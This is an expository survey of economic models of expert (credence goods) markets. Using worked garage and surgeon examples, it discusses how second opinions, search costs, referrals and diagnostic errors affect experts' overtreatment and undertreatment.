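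The expert diagnoses for free and charges 140 for an oil change that a discounter sells for 100. Once an owner knows that she needs only oil, she can go to the discounter and pay 130, including the cost of the trip. Only the owners who need engines stay, and the expert earns nothing on engines, so he can no longer afford to diagnose anybody. He can keep diagnosing honestly only if the extra trip costs the owner at least k/(1 − h).

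If experts stop giving advice, the owner has to guess which repair she needs. A failed repair would cost her the 1,000 dollars that a working car is worth, so her best choice is to buy an engine outright, for 530 dollars in all. With an honest diagnosis, she would have spent 350 dollars. She is 180 dollars worse off because experts could not get paid for the 20 dollars' worth of work that a diagnosis takes.

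Dulleck and Kerschbamer also find an equilibrium in which experts keep their customers by being slightly unreliable. An expert usually does the diagnosis but sometimes skips it and says "minor" anyway, so some owners get a minor repair on a car with a major problem. An owner who hears "minor" can't be sure it's true, so she values the expert's promise of compensation, which the discounter doesn't offer. In the example, experts diagnose about six times out of seven, so a "minor" verdict has a one in eight chance of being wrong, and the promise of 80 dollars is worth 10. Together with the 30-dollar trip she avoids, that exactly covers the 40-dollar markup, so she stays. By the model's formulas, she loses about 76 dollars compared with reliable diagnosis, which is still much better than guessing.

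A more familiar solution is to charge for the diagnosis and waive the fee if the customer has the repair done there, as many car and computer repair shops do. Customers then can't leave with free advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that an expert could abuse this arrangement. He could skip the diagnosis, recommend the major repair, and keep the fee by telling the customer that the parts will take weeks to arrive and that it would be better to go elsewhere.

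A manufacturer could instead refuse to supply discounters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a monopolist who did this would stop the free-riding but create other waste. For instance, some customers would pay for expert advice when they would do better to try the cheap product. Removing discounters might not be enough, since some experts could start specializing in minor repairs, as in Wolinsky's market.

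### Passing a customer on

A cheap garage in Wolinsky's equilibrium sends engine cases away because it can't make any money on them. In practice, a less qualified expert could often try the job and might succeed. Glazer and McGuire studied this in *The Economics of Referrals* (1991) and in a 1996 paper that Dulleck and Kerschbamer summarize. In the later paper, a "safe" expert can fix every problem, while a "risky" one may fail. The risky expert learns from his diagnosis how likely he is to succeed, but the customer doesn't. Glazer and McGuire ask when he should refer her to the safe expert.

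A risky expert's incentives are easy to get wrong. In a variant of the running example, an attempted repair costs a risky garage 100 dollars, and if it fails, the owner must spend 530 dollars on a trip to a safe garage and an engine. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above about 19 percent (100/530). A garage that is paid whether or not it succeeds will attempt every car. A garage that earns 200 dollars for a success and nothing for a failure will refer every car with less than a 50 percent chance, which is too many. Its incentives are right only if a success earns it 530 dollars, the full amount it saves the owner, and competition from other risky garages would make that price hard to keep.

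Paying for referrals also causes problems. Garicano and Santos, in *Referrals*, study cases where the person who diagnoses a problem is underqualified to fix it. If he can sell cases for a fixed price, he is tempted to keep the good ones and sell the bad ones, and buyers know this. He and the buyer can share the income instead, but then each gets only part of the reward for his own effort, and at worst, valuable work never gets passed on. Partnerships, whose members agree in advance how to divide both the work and the money, support some referrals that the market can't, but often by distorting the work that members keep for themselves. Grassi and Ma (2016) similarly find that referrals for a fee are inefficient in a market, and that an organization can fix this, but the expert who receives the referral then slacks off.

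Chen, Jungbauer and Satterthwaite (2025), in *Strategic Referrals among Experts*, model experts who are good at different kinds of problem and whose demand depends on their recent success rate. These experts protect their reputations by referring some cases that don't suit them, giving up income now for more customers later. But the market generally produces neither efficient referrals nor the best pattern of specialization, and Chen and colleagues think the adoption of AI could make this worse. They recommend that regulators allow alliances among small numbers of experts with complementary skills.

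### Selling only second opinions

Some firms specialize in second opinions. Sarvary (2002), in *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions*, gives the example of The Devil's Advocate, which is organized like a law firm but has no litigation practice and gets involved in a case only when a client wants a second opinion. His model explains this specialization without dishonesty. The advisers sell no repairs and always report what they find, but one is more accurate than the other and costs more to employ.

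Suppose the client is a company deciding whether to make a product that would cost 400,000 dollars to produce and bring in either a million or nothing, with equal chances. Without advice the company would go ahead, since its expected profit would be 100,000 dollars. One adviser predicts demand correctly 65 percent of the time, and the other 80 percent. Under Sarvary's formulas, the weaker adviser's forecast is worth 25,000 dollars and the better one's is worth 100,000, if the company can buy only one.

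Now suppose the company buys the weaker forecast first. If the forecast is good, the company keeps its original plan. If it is bad, the chance of success drops to 35 percent and the company would cancel, but it is much less sure of its decision than before. The better adviser's forecast is now worth 116,000 dollars, assuming the two advisers make their mistakes independently. If a forecast costs him 90,000 to produce, he earns 26,000 on the half of clients who come to him after bad news, or 13,000 per client on average. With the market to himself, he would earn only 10,000 per client. He is better off when a weaker competitor goes first, because the clients who then come to him are the ones who will pay the most.

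In Sarvary's market, as in Wolinsky's, everyone starts with the cheaper expert and only some go on to the more expensive one. But Sarvary's clients go on because they are still unsure, whereas car owners in Wolinsky's market have already learned from a cheap garage that they need an engine and only want it installed. Sarvary's model doesn't show whether a seller of second opinions would stay honest if he also sold the treatment.

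The split also requires the advisers to differ enough in quality and cost. It can't arise if their costs are the same or if advice costs almost nothing to produce. When both advisers are very accurate, or tend to make the same mistakes, a second forecast adds little, so they compete for the first sale. Sarvary sees this in auditing, where firms bid close to cost to win a new client. When both are unreliable and their mistakes are unrelated, each would rather go second, and clients consult them in random order. He compares this to the large information technology analysts, whose clients often hire several and complain about the quality of all of them. He also doubts that the split would last with more than a few sellers, because each further opinion is worth much less than the one before, and he notes that no firm seems to specialize in third opinions.

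## Does cheaper search make experts more honest?

Cheaper search should make experts more honest, because an owner who can get a second opinion by sending a photo is harder to fool than one who has to take a morning off work. This holds in the fixed-price market, where halving the cost of a visit cuts exaggeration by more than half, unless every garage always exaggerates.

But prices in that market can't change when search gets cheaper. If garages set their own prices, cheaper search also changes the profit they make on an honest oil change, which they give up when they lie. A garage that earns 100 dollars on an oil change therefore has more to lose by exaggerating than one that earns nothing.

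### When customers make the offers

*Competition in Markets for Credence Goods* (Wolinsky, 1995) replaces posted prices with simple bargaining. As Obradovits and Plaickner describe the model, customers make price offers to experts and can visit at most two. Experts either always overcharge or sometimes do. When they only sometimes overcharge, a customer who can't get the cheap repair from the first expert always visits a second.

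Wolinsky finds that exaggeration survives intense competition and raises the price of minor repairs above their cost. A simplified version with the running example's costs shows where this markup comes from. An owner offers a garage a low price for a minor repair. If the garage finds a minor problem, it can accept the offer or claim that the car needs an engine. If the owner hears that claim on her first visit, she drives to a second garage. If she hears it again there, she gives in and pays 500 dollars, so the lie earns the second garage 400. If garages exaggerate to 13 percent of the owners they see with minor problems, then 13 of every 113 minor-problem visits are second visits. Lying therefore earns 400 × 13/113 = 46 dollars on average, so no garage will accept less than 146 dollars for a repair that costs it 100.

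More garages wouldn't remove this markup, because it comes from the chance to lie. It would disappear only if garages never exaggerated, which is as impossible here as in the fixed-price market. Wolinsky also shows that customers do worse than they could, even given that experts know more.

### When customers compare prices as well

In *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2026), each garage chooses a recommendation and a price together after seeing the car. Owners learn neither until they arrive. Some owners, called shoppers, can visit every garage for free, perhaps because they know how to use a website that collects quotes. The others, called searchers, pay d for every visit after the first. Owners can verify which repair a garage carries out, so a garage that talks an owner into a new engine has to install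 one. Exaggeration here therefore means overtreatment. No garage can announce in advance that it does only minor repairs, which rules out specialization.

A low price attracts shoppers to a garage, but a higher price earns more from the searchers who happen to walk in. If all garages charged the same price above cost, one could undercut the rest by a dollar and take every shopper. If they all charged exactly their cost, one could charge a little more and still sell to searchers. Garages therefore pick their prices at random from a range, as in Stahl's 1989 model of ordinary shopping.

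To put numbers on this, suppose there are two garages, 30 percent of owners are shoppers, and the costs and the chance of a major problem are the same as before. The model requires major problems to be worth more to fix than minor ones, so let an owner be willing to pay up to 200 dollars to fix a minor problem and up to 3,000 to fix a major one. Cao and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

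| Cost of another visit, in dollars | Minor problems for which a garage recommends an engine | Average price paid by searchers with minor problems, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 245 |
| 150 | 44% | 376 |
| 100 | 73% | 507 |
| 60 | 95% | 612 |
| 20 | 0% | 152 |

Cheaper search makes garages less honest all the way down to about 52 dollars. Below about 28 dollars, all garages are honest. (Between 28 and 52 dollars, the model has no equilibrium in which both garages behave alike.)

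The explanation starts with what an owner can learn from an engine quote. An honest garage competes for shoppers, so it often quotes a low price for an engine. A dishonest garage is unlikely to win shoppers, because its rival may offer them an oil change. It aims at searchers instead and quotes at least 600 dollars. An engine quote below 600 dollars is therefore always honest. After a quote of 600 dollars or more, there is still an even chance that the owner's problem is minor. This is true even when exaggeration is rare, because honest garages then rarely quote that much either.

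A searcher who gets the highest engine quote could gain from another visit by finding a cheaper engine or by learning that she needs only oil. Garages set their highest engine price so that these possible gains together are worth exactly the cost of the visit, and she stays. When a visit costs 200 dollars, the chance of learning that she needs only oil is worth about 168 dollars and the chance of a cheaper engine about 32. If the cost of a visit falls to 100 dollars, the gains must fall to 100 too, or she would leave. More exaggeration lowers them because the next garage is less likely to tell her the truth. When garages exaggerate at a rate of 73 percent, the chance of an honest answer is worth only 55 dollars. The chance of a cheaper engine rises to 45 dollars because engine prices are higher and more spread out.

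This shows which rate of exaggeration fits each search cost, but not that a market would move from one rate to the other, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Suppose visits cost 100 dollars and garages exaggerate slightly more than 73 percent of the time. Another visit is then worth less than it costs, so owners accept higher engine prices, which make exaggerating even more profitable. An honest garage wins more shoppers when its rival exaggerates more, but in this example that gain is much too small to offset the higher engine prices. A small departure from 73 percent would therefore grow. Constant exaggeration is also an equilibrium at every cost in the table from 60 dollars up, and in that equilibrium cutting the cost from 200 to 100 dollars changes nothing.

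The effect of search cost reverses if the two repairs cost the garage nearly the same. An owner then saves little by learning that she needs only an oil change, and more exaggeration mainly raises prices and spreads them out, which makes another visit more valuable. In the example, this happens when the garage's costs for an engine and an oil change differ by less than about 48 dollars. If the difference is 20 dollars, garages go from always exaggerating to never exaggerating as the cost of a visit drops from 52 dollars to 38, which is the intuitive result. With three or more garages and a small cost difference, cheaper search can have either effect. It increases exaggeration where it is rare and reduces it where it is common.

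Adding experts doesn't reliably help either. In one of Cao and colleagues' numerical examples, going from two experts to five lowers the rate of exaggeration from 46 percent to 35 percent. In another, where the major treatment costs only a little more than the minor one, the rate rises from 12 percent to 72 percent.

Garages are honest at very low search costs because they earn the same markup on both repairs and so have no reason to sell a searcher an engine she doesn't need. The threat that she will leave limits both markups to the same amount, about 3.6 times the cost of a visit in the example. Once a visit costs more than 28 dollars, that limit exceeds 100 dollars, the largest markup an owner will pay on an oil change. The markup on engines can keep growing, so exaggeration becomes profitable.

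Cao and colleagues conclude that making search convenient enough, even if not free, would be a clear way to improve these markets. This depends on two of their assumptions. The first is that some owners can search for free. Otherwise, garages would charge the monopoly price however little a visit cost. The second is that owners can verify the repair. If they can't, a garage can bill for an engine without installing one, and some exaggeration remains even at very low search costs.

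### Catching a lie by accident

In the fixed-price market, owners who trust every garage have no reason to visit a second one. In Liu and Moriya's model, customers have a reason to keep looking because they also care how well an expert suits them, such as a doctor's manner or a contractor's availability. Each customer learns how well an expert suits her when she meets him, but the expert can't observe this. Experts are liable for the result, and customers can't verify the treatment.

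If all garages are honest, an owner who goes on searching is looking only for a better fit. Let x be the value in dollars of a garage's fit, which varies at random from garage to garage. Her best rule is to stay if x is at least x\*, the level at which the expected improvement from one more visit just covers its cost:

d = ∫ (x − x\*) dF(x), taken from x\* up to the best possible fit,

where F(x) is the share of garages with a fit below x. Suppose the fit is worth anything from 0 to 240 dollars, with all values equally likely, and a visit costs 7.50. Then x\* is 180. The next garage has a one in four chance of beating 180, by 30 dollars on average, and a quarter of 30 is 7.50.

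Now suppose that one garage lies to an owner who needs only oil. If she is on her first visit, she believes it, and if the garage suits her, she pays for an engine. If it doesn't suit her, she drives on to find a better fit, and the next garage tells her that she needs only oil. If she has already been to another garage, she has heard "minor" there and knows that the liar is wrong. (Liu and Moriya assume that the difference in price outweighs any difference in fit, so nobody who has heard "minor" pays for an engine.)

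With many garages, each in the example can expect 25 of every 100 minor-problem visits to be first visits. At the fixed prices of 200 and 500, telling the truth wins the 25 owners whom the garage suits and earns 25 × 100 = 2,500 dollars. Lying wins only the owners who are on their first visit *and* like the garage. That is a quarter of 25, or 6.25, and they bring in 6.25 × 400 = 2,500 dollars. Lying is no better than honesty, so the market can stay honest. The general condition, which holds for any number of garages, is

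(pH − cL)/(pL − cL) ≤ 1/(1 − F(x\*)).

The left side is the profit from a successful lie relative to an honest repair, which is 4 here. The right side grows as owners become pickier. If a visit costs 30 dollars, owners stay at half the garages they visit, and the right side is only 2, which is too small to keep garages honest. In this model, cheaper search makes experts more honest, and it can make them completely honest once the cost falls below some positive level.

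Cheaper search doesn't guarantee honesty, though. If every garage lies, owners again search only for fit. A garage that instead says "minor" wins the owner for certain but earns only 100 dollars. When visits cost almost nothing, owners visit every garage, so each garage wins an equal share of owners by lying. With four garages, a quarter of a 400-dollar profit is as good as a certain 100. Constant lying can therefore survive almost free search only if there are four garages or fewer.

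Sites such as HomeAdvisor and ZocDoc match customers with contractors and doctors, and they can leave out obvious mismatches. Suppose a platform removes the garages whose fit is worth less than 60 dollars. Owners get pickier, and x\* rises from 180 to 188. But with the worst garages gone, they reject 71 percent of the garages they visit instead of 75 percent. They therefore visit fewer garages and catch fewer lies, so the right side of the condition falls from 4 to about 3.5. A successful lie still pays 4 times as much as an honest repair, so the market no longer has an honest equilibrium.

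Liu and Moriya prove that screening has this effect if good fits are at least as common as poor ones. If poor fits are more common, the effect could go either way, since owners may raise their standards enough to keep searching as much as before. Such platforms may still be good for customers overall, because owners find garages that suit them better.

Letting garages set their own prices is a bigger threat to honesty. Owners who search for a better fit also compare prices, and in an honest market with many garages, competition leads to the same markup on both repairs. In the example with 7.50-dollar visits, that markup is 60 dollars, so an oil change costs 160 and an engine 560. A garage that sees a minor problem can claim that the car needs an engine and offer to do the job for 500. At that price, half of first-time visitors stay instead of a quarter. The garage then earns about 50 dollars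 per minor-problem visit by lying, compared with 15 by being honest.

If visits get even cheaper, both profits shrink in proportion, so lying still earns more than three times as much. Liu and Moriya find that honesty can survive price competition when visits are almost free and there are many experts, but only if very good fits are rare. The markup on honest work then shrinks more slowly as search gets cheaper. The difference between the two treatments' costs must also be neither too small nor too large. They conclude that policies to encourage search will do more for honesty when combined with price regulation.

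### When outside firms sell the cheap repair

In Obradovits and Plaickner's model, cheaper search makes honest work less profitable more directly. A mechanic who finds a snapped V-belt can't charge much for a new one, because other firms sell them cheaply. He could charge a lot more to replace an engine part, so he has a reason to say that one is broken instead.

The main model has a single expert, who can diagnose any fault and carry out either repair. Other firms sell minor repairs at cost, but each fixes only one kind of fault, and they don't diagnose faults or guarantee anything. Owners can verify the expert's work and hold him liable for it, so exaggeration again means overtreatment. They see his price only after they arrive, and every trip costs d, including a return trip to him.

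Once the expert tells an owner that she needs a V-belt, she can buy one elsewhere for 100 dollars plus the cost of the trip, d. He can therefore charge at most 100 + d for a minor repair, a markup of at most d. Nobody else sells major repairs. If the car is worth 1,000 dollars to her, he can charge 1,000 − d for an engine that costs him 500, and she will still come back to him after a cheap repair elsewhere fails. With d = 30, he earns 30 dollars on a minor repair and 470 on an engine. He has no reason to exaggerate only if the markup on a minor repair is at least as large as the markup on an engine, so d must be at least (1,000 − 500)/2 = 250 dollars.

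In the running example, Obradovits and Plaickner's formulas give the following results, if owners start at the expert:

| Cost of each trip, in dollars | Minor problems for which the expert recommends an engine | Owners who accept "engine" at once | Total gain per owner, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 100% | 400 |
| 225 | 100% | 100% | 275 |
| 100 | 43% | 25% | 450 |
| 30 | 19% | 6% | 590 |
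| 0 | 11% | 0% | 650 |

The last column is the value of a working car minus the cost of repairs and trips, whoever pays them. (Owners start at the expert because they don't know which part has failed. With three or more equally likely faults, it isn't worth guessing.)

When a trip costs 300 dollars, the expert can charge so much for minor repairs that he is honest. At 225 dollars, he tells every owner to replace the engine, and owners accept because trying a minor repair elsewhere is still too expensive. Below 200 dollars, some owners reject his recommendation and try a minor repair elsewhere first. He then has to exaggerate less often, because otherwise every owner would reject it. In this range, cheaper trips make him more honest, but he never becomes fully honest, even when trips are free.

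Some owners who reject the recommendation do need an engine. They pay for a minor repair that doesn't work, then make another trip back to the expert. This adds to the waste from unnecessary engines and from the extra trips by owners with minor problems who have them fixed elsewhere.

Total gain therefore doesn't rise steadily as trips get cheaper, although in this example it is still highest when they are free. If the engine costs the expert 950 dollars instead of 500, however, he is honest as long as a trip costs at least 25 dollars, because he makes so little profit on engines. At exactly 25 dollars, the gain per owner is 450 dollars, compared with 425 when trips are free, because the travel cost stops owners from wasting money on minor repairs that don't work.

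More experts may not help. If each trip costs 225 dollars, all the experts would recommend an engine and charge the same price, so nobody would gain by visiting a second one. At 100 dollars a trip, competition can lower the price of an engine from 900 to 800 dollars, but experts then exaggerate to half of the owners with minor problems, up from 43 percent. An honest equilibrium is also possible with several experts, but Obradovits and Plaickner suspect that experts would settle on the dishonest one, which they conjecture is more profitable for the experts.

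### Which assumptions flip the answer

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the profit on an honest minor repair. In all of them, cheaper search makes it easier to catch a lie, or at least to turn one down. This tends to make experts more honest if the profit on an honest minor repair stays the same. But if that profit shrinks along with the cost of search, experts also have less to lose by lying.

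| Market | What cheaper search does | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices, identical experts | Reduces exaggeration but doesn't end it | Every expert already exaggerates |
| Fixed prices, customers also want a good fit (Liu and Moriya) | Can make all experts honest | Experts set their own prices, or a platform removes poor fits |
| Customers make the offers (Wolinsky) | Exaggeration survives intense competition | Experts post prices in advance and can specialize |
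| Experts set prices and some customers search for free (Cao and colleagues) | Can increase exaggeration at first, then ends it | The two repairs cost nearly the same, or customers can't verify the repair |
| Outside firms sell only minor repairs (Obradovits and Plaickner) | Makes an honest expert dishonest, then gradually more honest | Outside firms sell major repairs too |

The same reasoning about markups explains the last entry in the table. If owners could also buy an engine elsewhere at cost, the cost of a trip would limit the expert's markup on both repairs equally, and he would have no reason to prefer selling engines.

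Cheaper search is therefore most likely to help where experts can't set their own prices, as in healthcare, where prices are often regulated. Where experts can set their prices, the effect depends on how far search costs fall. In the example from Cao and colleagues' model, cutting the cost of a visit from 200 dollars to 100 can make garages much less honest, while cutting it to 20 makes them all honest.

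## What if an honest expert can be wrong, or can do too little?

In the garage markets so far, a mechanic who examines a car knows what is wrong with it, so if one garage says "engine" and the next says "minor", the first one must have lied. Once honest garages can make mistakes, conflicting diagnoses no longer prove that the first garage lied.

Suppose every garage diagnoses a car correctly nine times in ten, whichever problem the car has, and exaggerates the problem to 13 percent of the owners whose problems look minor to it. The table shows the results for 1,000 owners who each visit two garages. Half of the owners have a minor problem.

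| What happens at the first garage | Owners who hear "engine" there | Of these, owners who hear "minor" at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Minor problem, and the garage lies | 59 | 46 |
| Minor problem, and the garage misreads it | 50 | 39 |
| Major problem, and the garage reads it correctly | 450 | 39 |

An owner who hears "engine" and then "minor" belongs somewhere in the last column. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first garage lied to her is

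46 / (46 + 39 + 39) ≈ 37 percent.

It is almost as likely that the first garage made an honest mistake, or that it was right and the second garage is wrong. (The table leaves out owners whose first garage misread a major problem as minor and then lied, since fewer than one owner in 1,000 would hear that lie and then hear "minor" from the second garage.) If garages read 99 cars in 100 correctly, the chance that the first garage lied rises to about 87 percent.

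Even two honest garages would disagree on 18 percent of cars at the lower accuracy. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which may not be true of AI models built in similar ways.

### More accurate diagnosis, more lies

The 13 percent figure comes from a market in which garages never make mistakes, and it will change when they do. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, find that when experts get better at recognizing minor problems, more frequent fraud may offset the improvement. Customers seek second opinions as often as before.

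The fixed-price market, with its prices of 200 and 500 dollars, shows how this can happen. Suppose garages recognize every major problem but misread a minor one with probability e, and lie about the minor problems they do recognize with probability w. An owner can't tell a mistake from a lie, and for her decision it makes no difference. She cares how often a garage says "engine" about a minor problem for either reason, which is

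e + (1 − e)w.

A car owner is indifferent about checking when garages misdiagnose 13 percent of minor problems, whether by mistake or by lying, so in equilibrium the total stays there. If garages misread 10 percent of minor problems, they lie about only 3 percent of the rest. If better training cuts the error rate to 5 percent, they lie about 8 percent, and if it eliminates errors, they lie about 13 percent. Owners still accept about one in six first "engine" diagnoses.

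The training does save resources, because a garage that misreads a minor problem installs an engine, whereas a lying garage only bills for one. But the customer pays the same either way, so the garage keeps the saving.

Better diagnosis helps owners only if diagnosis was bad to begin with. When garages misdiagnose 20 percent of minor problems, honest mistakes alone are enough to make every owner check, and lying is unprofitable when every owner checks. Improving diagnosis from there helps owners until the error rate falls to 13 percent.

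Baumann and Rasch report that the effects are more complicated when experts can also misread major problems. One complication in the running example is that a verdict of "minor" no longer proves that the problem is minor. A liable garage that gives this verdict by mistake has to install an engine for the price of an oil change, so an owner who needs an engine would want to find such a garage.

### Shopping for a mistake

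This gives owners a reason to search other than catching liars. Wolinsky showed that when experts can misdiagnose, customers who search make others worse off (a negative externality), and that this tends to raise prices.

As one illustration, suppose all garages in the running example are honest and recognize every minor problem, but mistake one dead engine in ten for a minor problem. They must honor their estimates, and competition keeps prices at cost. If 100 owners make one visit each, 55 of them get the cheap estimate, including five who need an engine. The 55 repairs cost the garages 50 × 100 + 5 × 500 = 7,500 dollars, so the price of a minor repair is about 136 dollars, while the price of an engine is 500.

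An owner who hears "engine" now has a 10 percent chance that the next garage will get it wrong and save her 364 dollars. That chance is worth 36 dollars and the trip costs 30, so she goes. Each owner who succeeds gets a 500-dollar engine at the minor price, and garages have to raise that price to cover the loss. The minor price stops rising at 200 dollars, because a 10 percent chance of saving 300 dollars is worth 30 dollars, the cost of the trip.

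By then, about 17 of the 50 owners with dead engines are getting them replaced at the minor price, and everyone who needs only oil pays 200 dollars instead of 136. The searchers don't gain overall either, because they spend as much on trips as they gain from mistakes. The average owner's total cost rises from 330 dollars to 365.

### Experts whose skill customers can't see

Some experts make more mistakes than others. Radiologists in the United States, for instance, differ in how well they diagnose pneumonia. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, ask what happens when customers can't tell good diagnosticians from bad ones. In their main model, customers can verify the treatment but can't hold the expert liable, and must stay with the one expert they visit. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's benchmark model, posted prices were enough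 to get every customer the right treatment under these conditions.

In this model, a skilled garage is always right, and a weak one is right with probability q, which is at least one half. Suppose q is 55 percent. When a weak garage in the running example diagnoses a minor problem, there is a 45 percent chance that the car needs an engine. A working car is worth 1,000 dollars, so relying on the diagnosis and changing only the oil carries an expected loss of 450 dollars. Installing an engine avoids that loss and costs 400 dollars more than an oil change. The weak garage therefore does better to ignore its diagnosis and put an engine in every car. Following the diagnosis becomes worthwhile once q exceeds 60 percent.

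If owners can't tell whether a garage is skilled or weak, even skilled garages may recommend the major treatment to everyone. Liu and colleagues find an equilibrium in which all garages do this. In the example, each repair then creates 500 dollars of value, compared with 700 when a skilled garage follows its diagnosis. A skilled garage could try to distinguish itself by posting equal markups, so that it has no reason to exaggerate. But a weak garage could post the same prices, and an owner who sees them may assume the garage is weak and refuse to pay extra for its diagnosis.

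In this equilibrium, a larger share of skilled garages makes no difference, because nobody uses their skill. Neither does raising the weak garages' accuracy from 50 to 59 percent. Above 60 percent, however, owners will pay extra for a diagnosis even if they assume the garage is weak, so garages can profit from offering one and the equilibrium disappears. Money spent on improving accuracy may therefore be wasted unless the improvement is large enough to pass that threshold.

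The same market also has better equilibria, including an efficient one in which skilled garages follow their diagnoses and weak ones do whatever is best for the customer. But Liu and colleagues' model doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. They suggest certifying experts, so that customers can see who is skilled, or fining experts for repairs that fail.

Even a small fine removes the equilibrium in which everyone gets an engine. A skilled garage can then charge slightly less for engines and earn a slightly higher markup on minor repairs. It has good reason to be honest at these prices, since it never pays the fine. A weak garage with the same prices would keep installing engines, because following its diagnosis would too often lead to a fine. The owner gains either way, so she has no reason to stay away. But a large fine can do harm by pushing weak garages to install engines even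 when following their diagnoses would be better.

(Liu and colleagues treat skill as fixed. If a garage could improve its accuracy only through effort that customers can't see, it would make none.)

### The loser's curse

*The loser's curse in the search for advice* (Au, 2019) shows that collecting several opinions can fail to solve the problem that any one of them may be wrong, even when the experts have no interest in performing an operation they know to be wrong.

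A patient in his model consults surgeons one after another about an operation. Suppose she and the surgeon who operates each gain 100 if she needs the operation. If she has it without needing it, she loses 200 and the surgeon loses 100. A surgeon who doesn't operate on her gets nothing. Each surgeon runs his own test and says yes or no, without knowing what the others have told her. A surgeon who says no won't operate.

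With these payoffs, a surgeon is willing to operate if he thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the patient needs the operation. The patient has more to lose and wants to be at least 67 percent sure she needs it.

A surgeon's answer affects his own payoff only if a yes from him would lead the patient to have the operation with him, so he should decide what to say as if it would. A patient who can easily consult other surgeons will go ahead only after hearing a good deal of favorable advice. If his yes would be enough to convince her, the other surgeons have probably been encouraging. That is evidence for the operation, and it makes him readier to recommend it than his own test alone would justify.

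The size of this effect depends on the test. Suppose the patient has a 50 percent chance of needing the operation before the test, and the worst possible result is 0.6 times as likely in a patient who needs the operation as in one who doesn't. After that result, a surgeon who knew he was the only one consulted would put the chance at 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent, and say no.

Now suppose that consultations are almost free and that the surgeon's yes barely changes the patient's mind, because surgeons say yes so often. His yes can settle the matter only if she is already about 67 percent sure (odds of two to one). The bad result lowers those odds to 1.2 to one, or 55 percent, so he says yes even after that result. Every other surgeon does the same, which makes their advice worthless. The patient is still only 50 percent sure, so she doesn't have the operation.

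Au calls this the loser's curse, because a surgeon who ignored what the patient must have heard elsewhere would say no too often and lose operations worth doing. Surgeons avoid the curse by saying yes more often, so the patient gets worse advice. Cheaper consultations can make the advice even worse. A patient who can afford more opinions will want more certainty before she decides, so a surgeon whose yes would still persuade her can infer that the earlier advice was even more favorable.

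When consultations are nearly free, advice breaks down completely in the example because 0.6 is more than 0.5, the surgeon's loss divided by the patient's. If the worst result were stronger evidence against the operation, at 0.2 instead of 0.6, some advice could still be useful. By Au's formulas, unlimited opinions would then be worth at most 30 to the patient, while a single opinion could be worth almost 40 if the test were good at identifying patients who need the operation.

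The conclusion reverses if some test result can prove that the operation is wrong. Surgeons still say yes almost every time, but a no now means that the surgeon has seen something close to proof. A patient who doesn't need the operation will hear a no if she asks enough surgeons, so she learns the truth when opinions are nearly free.

They would also lead her to the truth if surgeons simply reported what their own tests showed. The curse therefore arises only if surgeons reason carefully about advice they haven't heard, and Au's paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether they do.

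The problem arises because the patient can stop whenever she is satisfied. If she committed in advance to consult, say, 20 surgeons and follow the majority, one surgeon's vote would matter only when the others were almost evenly split. Such a split would not be evidence for the operation, so surgeons would have reason to take their own tests seriously. Au proves that with enough surgeons, such a vote almost always gives the right answer. He also suggests higher consultation fees, contracts that forbid second opinions, and advisers who commit to never operating.

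### When a cheap repair fails

Mistakes also make it harder to hold experts liable. If honest mechanics sometimes misdiagnose a car, a failed repair doesn't prove that anyone cheated. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and studies a market without liability, where an expert can sell a minor treatment that he knows won't work.

In the main model, some experts are always honest, and the rest do whatever pays best. All of them diagnose perfectly and carry out the treatment they recommend. Prices are fixed, and the major treatment is more profitable. A customer has time for two visits, and experts know which visit she is on. If the first repair fails, she can go back to the same expert, which costs her less than finding a new one.

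To fit these assumptions, let an engine cost the owner 700 dollars and a minor repair 200, so that a garage earns 200 on an engine and 100 on a minor repair. Half the garages are honest and half the cars need engines. A visit to a new garage costs 30 dollars and a return visit costs 10. Xu and colleagues' formulas then give this equilibrium:

- Dishonest garages recommend a minor repair to every first-time visitor with a major problem.
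- They recommend an engine to 14 percent of first-time visitors with minor problems.
- Owners accept every minor repair that a garage recommends, but only half of the engines that a first garage recommends.

If a dishonest garage finds a dead engine and tells the truth, only half of owners agree to the engine work, so the garage earns 100 dollars on average. If it sells a minor repair instead, it earns 100 dollars at once and another 200 when the owner comes back for the engine. She spends 200 + 10 + 700 = 910 dollars in total, while an honest garage would have charged her 700. One in four owners pays for a repair that fails.

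Owners know all this but still accept the minor repair. An owner who hears "minor" faces a 35 percent chance that the repair won't work, and accepting it costs her about 448 dollars on average, including the engine she may need later. Going to another garage instead would cost her about 567 dollars, because she would pay for another trip, and a dishonest second garage would know that this was her last visit and sell her an engine whatever was wrong.

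When the repair fails, she also knows that the garage cheated her, since garages in this model don't make mistakes. She still goes back, because by then it is clear that she needs an engine, every garage will sell her one for 700 dollars, and the first garage is the easiest to reach. If resentment made going back worse for her than finding a new garage, dishonest garages that knew their customers' histories would stop undertreating. A damaged reputation or a lawsuit might also deter them, but the model includes neither.

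Second opinions are part of the cause of undertreatment here, because owners who hear "engine" often leave and a cheap repair is the safer way to keep them. Xu and colleagues isolate this motive by making the expert deduct the price of the failed repair from the price of the major one. Undertreatment can still occur if minor problems and honest experts are common and the price difference is large enough, because the cheap repair still secures the later sale. Even so, lower search costs generally reduce both overtreatment and undertreatment in their model.

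Equal markups, which kept garages honest in the benchmark model, don't prevent undertreatment. If a car has a major problem, a garage that earns 100 dollars on either repair can earn 200 by selling the minor repair first and the major one afterward. Xu and colleagues also let experts set their own prices in a market where all experts are dishonest and most problems are minor. In the equilibrium they identify, experts choose equal markups, tell the truth about minor problems, and undertreat every major one.

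An expert gains less from undertreatment if the customer may not notice in time that the repair failed, because then she won't return for a second sale. He also gains less if staff or equipment shortages often stop him from doing major work. Customers who know about these shortages become suspicious of cheap repairs. When shortages are frequent and most problems are major, an expert who can do major work recommends it truthfully.

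Sharing a customer's history with experts can protect her, even if they are dishonest. An expert who knows that she is on her last visit gains nothing from a repair that fails, so he won't undertreat her. That makes a second opinion safer to seek. If experts can't see her history, she risks undertreatment at the second visit too, so she may accept whatever the first expert recommends.

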